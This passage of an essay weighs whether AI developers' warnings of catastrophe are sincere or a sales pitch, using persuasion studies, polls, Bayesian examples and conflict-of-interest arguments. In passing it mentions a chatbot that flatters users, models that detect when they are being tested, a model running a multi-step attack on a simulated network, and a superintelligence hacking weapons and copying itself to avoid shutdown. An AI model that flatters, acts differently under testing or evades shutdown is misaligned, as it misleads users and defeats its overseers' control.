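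A longer argument may change people's views more than a headline does. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book, and 89 answered the same questions both times. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

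These figures are weak evidence about the general public, because people who go to hear a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already interested. The study also had no control group, and Soares co-wrote both it and the book. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, since the experts had probably heard the arguments before.

### Forbidden fruit

The charge that warnings help AI companies sell their products depends most on how customers respond. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, wrote that fear had "worked brilliantly" for technology companies and was the ultimate sales pitch. Older research on warnings about very different products gives this idea some support.

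In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels on violent television programmes could make people more eager to watch, and that a warning from an authority was more likely to attract viewers than to put them off. Researchers call this the forbidden fruit effect. When a warning puts people off, they call it the tainted fruit effect. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt, 2012) cites a later overview in which high age ratings and content warnings attracted children aged 8 to 17 but may have put off younger ones.

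A violence label can attract viewers who want violence and teenagers who want to watch because adults would rather they didn't. A hospital buying software to write discharge letters has neither motive, and the manager who signs the contract may have to defend it to a board. Warnings about AI are more likely to attract people who try a chatbot at home out of curiosity. Mythos came closest to forbidden fruit for businesses because most of them could not get it, but a bank also had a practical reason to want a tool that found the holes in its software before criminals did.

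#### Adverts that admit a weakness

When a company admits that its product is dangerous, customers may decide that it is honest and believe its other claims. Daniel O’Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed studies of messages that mention a point against their own side. According to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, he combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. He found that it matters whether the speaker answers the point:

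| Kind of message | Point against it answered | Point against it left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No clear difference from a one-sided advert, though few studies tested this | More credible, but no more persuasive |
| Other subjects, such as politics | More credible and more persuasive | No more credible, and less persuasive |

Martin Eisend's 2006 review of advertising research likewise found that adverts admitting a weakness were more credible.

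Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he left that point unanswered. Amodei's September essay described a danger and then proposed three steps to deal with it. If people treat such statements as political argument, O'Keefe's results suggest that statements like Amodei's persuade better than simple optimism and statements like Hubinger's persuade worse. If people treat them as advertising, Hubinger's post might make Anthropic more believable without selling more of its products.

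But the effects may be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, looked at 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to admit the other side's points, and found that which option a persuader chose made little difference on average. Advertisers also tend to admit to minor faults. A hotel might concede that its rooms are small, and guests who value the location will still book, but admitting that the building may collapse would drive guests away even if it made the owner seem honest.

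Credibility could still help an AI developer that sells to businesses, because a buyer who trusts the company about danger may also trust it about reliability or data protection. But the buyer can then test the system, and its performance will probably matter more than anyone's warnings about catastrophe.

### Warnings attached to AI products

More recent experiments have put warnings on AI systems themselves. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. One group saw no label, and a second saw one that said only that they were talking to an AI. A third group learned that the chatbot tended to be sycophantic, and a fourth also learned how this could affect them.

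The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. The wish to use it again fell by 0.15 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.11 with the longer one. A fall of 0.15 means the average person who saw the warning was keener to return than about 44% of those who saw no label, rather than the 50% expected if it had no effect. Most effects were smaller than the minimum the researchers had said in advance would interest them, and the labels did little to stop people from following the chatbot's advice.

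In *Safety Nudges* (2026), users rated chatbots before and after a period in which a tool warned them of risks during their conversations. They became less confident that the answers were correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, so something else that happened in those weeks might explain the change.

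Lower trust could reduce sales. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay for AI services that act on their behalf. Among the 2,426 people in the analysis of monthly payments, each extra unit of trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay anything. If half of the people at one level of trust would pay, about 60% of those one unit higher would. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. People who like AI may both trust it and pay for it, so this survey cannot show that a warning that reduced trust would reduce sales.

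A warning that a model can break into a bank could help sell it, because the warning also suggests a useful ability, whereas a warning that a chatbot flatters its users too much only describes a defect. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but they did not report whether the headlines made people think it better at ordinary work. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether calling an AI system dangerous makes people more likely to buy it.

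#### How to test the sales pitch

Researchers already have a suitable method. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) gave each participant six choices between two imaginary AI assistants, with the option of taking neither. The price varied at random, as did three features: whether staff read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether the answers included advertising. The researchers assumed that each plan had a score for each customer:

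score = (weight of each feature × whether the plan has it) + (weight of price × price) + chance

The weights are estimated from people's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price, and ignoring the minus sign, gives the feature's value in dollars. People would pay $11.20 a month to stop staff from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid advertising and $2.97 to keep their data out of training.

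To test whether warnings help sales, someone could add a line to some of the plans saying that the maker has warned that its models could be catastrophically dangerous. Suppose each extra dollar a month lowers a plan's score by 0.05. If the warning raises the score by 0.10, the company could charge $2 more a month and the plan would score the same as before. If it lowers the score by 0.10, the company would have to cut its price by $2 a month to make up for it. Other plans should say instead that the model did well in tests, because critics argue that warnings of danger sell a product better than ordinary praise does.

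The participants should include people who buy software for companies, since company contracts are worth far more than household subscriptions. Even then, they would be choosing between imaginary plans, and might choose differently when spending a real budget.

### Why Americans turned against AI

Polls show that the public is wary of AI. If frightening people sold AI to the public, one might expect the public to have warmed to it by now. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. Fortune (2026) reports that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a poll of 1,397 adults that March, found that 80% were concerned about AI and that 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their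 daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

The warnings about Mythos and Coxon's resignation came after the March polls, so they could not have affected those results. The warnings of 2023 are also an unlikely cause. According to Semafor's report on a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when nearly four in ten said AI did more harm than good, up from 31%. If the 2023 statement on extinction had turned people against AI, attitudes should have worsened sooner. In Britain, the share of people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits did rise by five points between July 2022 and August 2023, according to Brookings, but ChatGPT also came out in that period.

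People mostly complain about AI for reasons other than extinction. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), jobs, power bills and data centres had soured Americans on AI long before the September argument about extinction.

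Company leaders may still have increased the fear of unemployment. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls. Amodei made his prediction about office jobs during that year, but people were also using AI more, and some could see which parts of their work it could do. The polls can't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

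### What unpopularity costs

Many people use AI even though it is unpopular. In an NBC News poll, most voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 56% said they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the past two or three months. Quinnipiac found that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year before, although only 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time.

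Public opposition also harms the industry in other ways. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 48 data-centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or that were delayed in 2025. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion project, which was then blocked. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only these three reasons, so respondents could not choose fear of what the AI might do.

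Most people also want more regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 65% in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults. Anthropic has asked for some new rules, so it might welcome part of this demand, but voters angry about jobs and electricity could ask for rules it opposes. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. The article argues that warnings can frighten consumers but win over investors by suggesting that only a few companies can build AI safely. It also acknowledges that the executives may simply be honest.

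Fear of losing a job may lead even people who dislike AI to pay for it. A 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina told researchers that she felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for work, even if it conflicted with her ethics, because she was afraid of being left behind by people who used it. That fear is much more ordinary than fear of extinction and is probably a better reason to buy a subscription.

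## What a conflict of interest proves about a warning

Even if someone ran the missing experiment and found that warnings of catastrophe sell AI, the result would not show how likely a catastrophe is. People who call the warnings marketing often go on to dismiss the danger anyway. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. AI developers and others who warn of catastrophe gain when people believe them.
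2. People who gain from a claim tend to exaggerate it.
3. So a warning from these people deserves less weight than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain.
4. So the warning is probably false.

Whether people who warn about AI gain from it depends on who is listening. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) compares AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave will leave the whole family unable to work and may also wipe out humanity. Smith would show the salesman out and call the FBI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasised efficiency and empowerment, showing AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies choose their paid advertising carefully, so this counts against the idea that fear sells AI to households. Serazio still thinks the warnings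 help sell AI, "intentional or not", because people will let it into every part of their lives only if they think it is good enough, and a technology that could kill everyone sounds very capable.

People who gain from a claim tend to exaggerate it, as the security industry's figures suggest, so it is reasonable to give their claims less weight. But their interest doesn't show that the warning is probably false. If it did, the danger would be probably imaginary, because Amodei profits from warning of it, and also probably real, because Nvidia's Jensen Huang denies it and gains if investors ignore talk of doom. Philosophers call the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy.

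A speaker's interests matter when listeners have only the speaker's word. Evan Hubinger published no calculation for his estimate of more than 10%, so anyone who adopts the figure is relying on his judgement and honesty. But when Anthropic said that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the system's maintainers could check the code, so Anthropic's motives no longer mattered for that claim.

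### The critics' best arguments

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the incentives for doomsaying in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. The familiar ones are burdening competitors, exciting investors, getting cheap publicity, and winning customers for firms that help others comply with new laws. He adds that fear lets a company or a legislator play the saviour by promising safety that rivals don't offer.

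Ng also describes how an honest person can drift into exaggeration. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention or praise, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, they find it hard to go back because they want to stay consistent with what they said earlier. Incentives could distort a warning this way without anybody lying, though a sceptic with an appreciative audience could drift the same way.

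Ng does not treat his list of incentives as a refutation. He writes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about a policy's effects. He has interests of his own, since he invests in AI start-ups and joined Amazon's board in 2024. He also calls the extinction scenarios closer to science fiction than science, a separate claim that his list does not support.

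#### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" to describe critics who believe a company's boasts and turn them into threats. A Vice podcast episode about the idea applied it to fears of superintelligence. Some writers now use the word differently. Jones, for example, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to promote their own technology.

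*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that attempt impossible tasks, gives an example of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense. A US senator worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper argues that people do not express emotions uniformly enough for the software to work that well. A law based on the senator's fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants, and the warning would help the manufacturers by suggesting that their product works.

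The criti-hype argument is convincing because there is separate evidence that the software cannot do what its makers say. Without such evidence, calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the claim it spreads is inflated, which the critic needs to prove. For AI hacking, the AI Security Institute's tests showed that much of what Anthropic had described was real.

Vinsel also makes an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023, he argues that business futurists and analysts have a poor record of forecasting what technology will do. That record is a better reason to ignore a forecaster than a large salary is, because it concerns accuracy. A bad record is also a reason to ignore confident forecasts that nothing will go wrong.

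According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel similarly complained in 2024 that academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology often study whichever new invention is attracting hype, even though few people use it yet.

#### Research that outsiders cannot repeat

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, attack the evidence behind the warnings. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics, is covered by trade secrecy and cannot be reproduced. OpenAI, for instance, said GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but would not let anyone see the data. People who fear extinction from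 AI then cite this kind of research.

This is a good reason to discount what developers publish about their own models. It is weaker now than in early 2024, when the article appeared, because outsiders now test some of the models themselves. Bender and Hanna also claimed that language models cannot reason and are like enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. This claim has held up badly, because a Magic 8 Ball could not have carried out the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview completed in three of its ten attempts.

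Hanna told KQED that at a US Senate forum in late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the participants for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. A senator learns from the answers what the people in the room believe, so it matters a good deal who was invited.

### The replies

Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, answered the critics in The Obsolete Newsletter. His main evidence was that most technology bosses play the danger down. He also quoted an unnamed employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was usually genuine. That employee, however, has an interest in the matter. Lovely made a sounder general point that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and that people should judge arguments and evidence on their merits.

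A reader objected that Sam Altman appeared to have talked up the danger while he needed money and played it down once safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more from the hype than anyone else, but he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the three arguments against existential risk that they thought most popular in the press. None of the three is that the danger is unreal because the people warning of it make money. The closest to that is the distraction claim. They reply that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down, and that frightening politicians would be a dangerous way for a company to avoid regulation.

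The other two arguments are about the danger itself. One is that the serious risks come from careless or malicious people, so society should concentrate on human failings and has little need to study machines taking over. The other is that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. For example, people could refuse it control of weapons, switch it off, or decline to build it in the first place, as the psychologist Steven Pinker advised for a doomsday computer.

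Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could gain access to weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They find Pinker's advice more promising, but following it would require companies to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate, and no laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Readers can judge which side has the stronger argument without knowing what anyone involved earns.

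### How much to discount a warning

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a warning, it says:

chance that the danger is real, after a warning = (starting belief × chance of a warning if the danger is real) ÷ (overall chance of a warning)

Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that the danger is real. A disinterested expert would give a warning 70% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. After hearing the expert, the listener's belief should be:

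(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 64%

A seller who gains from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The same calculation puts the probability that the danger is real, given the seller's warning, at 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27%. The table adds two more speakers. All the percentages are invented to show how the rule works.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's belief after a warning |
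|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Seller who gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Someone who always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Firm that gains from calm | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The seller's warning is weak evidence, but it still raises the listener's belief that the danger is real from 20% to 27%. If the speaker would have warned her whatever the facts, her belief would stay at 20% rather than fall. After hearing the seller, she still thinks the danger is probably not real, but only because she doubted it from the start.

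A warning should lower her belief in the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is not real. That could happen if companies with dangerous products kept quiet for fear of lawsuits while companies with harmless products boasted that they were dangerous. If sellers warned 40% of the time when the danger was real and 60% when it was not, a warning would cut her belief from 20% to about 14%. Critics who infer from the profit motive alone that the danger is unlikely would have to show that AI developers behave like this. GPT-2 and Mythos are only two cases, but they suggest the opposite, because the more dangerous model came with the stronger warning.

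A listener would learn more from a seller's silence than from a warning. The seller in the example stays quiet 10% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it is not, so silence should cut the listener's belief in the danger to about 6%. Likewise, if Anthropic's safety staff stopped worrying, that would be notable evidence that the risk is lower.

Much of the disagreement over whether AI executives' warnings are sincere is about how often they would warn if there were no danger. Suppose they would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is. After hearing a warning, the reader should raise that to 43% if they think executives would warn only 30% of the time without any danger, but only to 21% if they think executives would do so 85% of the time.

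#### Many warnings at once

Ten unreliable sellers would be persuasive together if they had reached their views separately. In the example, their ten warnings would raise the listener's belief from 20% to about 94%. If nine of them were only repeating the tenth, it would rise to 27%, the same as after one warning. Employees of one company read the same internal documents and one another's posts, so a dozen alarmed posts from Anthropic employees are much weaker evidence than a dozen separate judgements. This also applies to people with nothing to sell. The AI professors who signed the 2023 statement had read many of the same papers, so a hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions.

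### What money does to drug studies

Nobody has measured how often AI developers raise false alarms. The best available comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of manufacturers' studies of their own drugs and devices, in which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and they reached favourable conclusions more often.

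Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, half of which work. Independent studies report good results for 30 of the 50 that work and 10 of the 50 that don't, so a drug with a good result has a 75% chance of working. Sponsored studies would report about 51 good results instead of 40. Even if all the extra ones were for useless drugs, a drug with a good result would still have a 59% chance of working, so a doctor who concluded that it was probably useless would be wrong.

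The review also shows a limit to Lovely's advice to judge evidence on its merits. The usual checks for sloppy methods did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies were more likely to report that they had properly concealed which patients got the real treatment. If trained reviewers cannot find the bias by inspecting the methods, a newspaper reader is unlikely to find it in a company's safety report. People who can't check a claim themselves do better to take into account who paid for it.

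The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results. Readers of a developer's report may therefore learn more from the test scores than from the summary.

The comparison has a weakness, because drug companies exaggerate how good their products are, while AI developers are accused of exaggerating how dangerous theirs are. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers on how sponsorship affects the reporting of side effects, too few to show a difference in either direction. Their review is therefore a better reason to distrust a developer who says a model works well than one who says it could cause a catastrophe. It supports distrust of the warnings only if danger is itself a selling point, which the critics are trying to establish.

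### Warnings against the speaker's interest

The last row of the table describes a firm that loses money when people are alarmed and warns them anyway. Its warning raises the listener's belief to 50%, much higher than the seller's warning does. So it makes sense to look for warnings from people who stand to lose by giving them.

Jacob Coxon is a good example, though less pure than he first seemed. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but kept his shares in OpenAI, which investors reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November. AFP reported in The Standard (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026) that he called this stake "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November and explained why he was keeping it: "I like money, bro." After being mocked online, he promised to give the stake's full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any. He now hopes to work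 for a non-profit, perhaps in the same field.

Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon believes his warning, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His warning is therefore mostly a prediction about what competition will do, which outsiders can assess about as well as he can. He is better placed than outsiders to report that models now detect when people are testing them, which he said had become routine in his work.

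Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of work that was largely his own. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, never took a job at a big technology company, and Lovely cites him as an expert with no stake in the answer. Neither man is entirely disinterested, since both have become far more famous because of their warnings, and in 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that relies on donors who worry about AI. These interests are small compared with Amodei's shares. But Yann LeCun, whose standing in the field is comparable, thinks the fear is nonsense. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the leading experts disagree so widely that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong, so listeners cannot settle the matter by finding an honest expert.

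Less famous researchers may be a better guide, because there are more of them. Smith cites a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third of whom put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Most of them make their living from AI and would suffer if governments restricted it. But researchers give up nothing by answering an anonymous survey, and they may not have thought about the question for long.

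Government testers such as the AI Security Institute have no product to sell, but public worry may increase a ministry's budget, and the institute needs developers' permission to test their models. The institute's greatest advantage is that it publishes measurements. These cover hacking and other abilities that models already have, so they support warnings of catastrophe more directly than warnings of extinction.

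#### People who gain from denial

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the argument from self-interest to those who dismiss the danger. He compared AI companies with the tobacco firms that called cigarettes safe and the oil firms that denied climate change. He also cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. Researchers whose careers, funding and share options depend on AI may fear that admitting any danger will lead to delays or a ban.

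After a paper on how someone might deliberately build a harmful AI, senior researchers who were worried about its effect on AI funding contacted its authors. These researchers had a financial reason to want less said about the danger, and they acted on it. According to a 2024 whistleblower complaint to US regulators, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, OpenAI went further and used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. If so, the public heard fewer warnings from OpenAI employees than they wanted to give.

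None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong, just as Amodei's fortune does not show that he is. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic had a hidden motive. They are less careful when defending their own side. They argue that safety research cannot be much of a scheme for making money, because humanity would be better off if the problem proved easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs. That may be true, but the researchers could still want to keep their jobs.

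### People who build what they fear

An AI company can raise false alarms even if everyone who works there is sincere. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 skilled AI researchers think AI may well kill everyone. Of these, 150 refuse to work on it, and 50 decide that careful people should build it first. A company founded on that idea will recruit mainly from the 50. A reporter who interviews its staff will hear the same sincere fear from all of them. But she would have heard the same if only 60 of the 1,000 had been worried, provided the 50 were among them. She can't tell from the staff's agreement how common the fear is among experts.

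OpenAI and Anthropic both began more or less this way. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, but that people at Anthropic understood it well. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he added that Anthropic's staff were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Seymour put it more bluntly in Jacobin: "The risk is the justification". Smith suggests another motive: some people think AI will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Someone with that hope might accept a risk that other people would not.

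Lovely is willing to bet that a decade ago the founders of the leading AI companies were saying roughly what they believed. OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so a profit motive is less likely. But a selection effect remains, because people with those beliefs were the ones who founded the companies.

Sinclair's remark suggests which belief of Anthropic's staff deserves the most suspicion. The most comfortable belief for people paid to build AI would be that it is safe. Believing that it could kill everyone is uncomfortable, unless they also believe that the danger will be smaller if their own company leads. An engineer who believes both can keep the job, the shares and a clear conscience. The profit motive is therefore a modest reason to doubt Anthropic's staff when they say that AI is dangerous, and a much stronger reason to doubt them when they say that Anthropic must build it.

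An outsider can accept the danger and still reject the conclusion that a careful company should race to build AI, as Coxon does. He said the industry's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive paranoia, and that companies could use it to justify pressing ahead.
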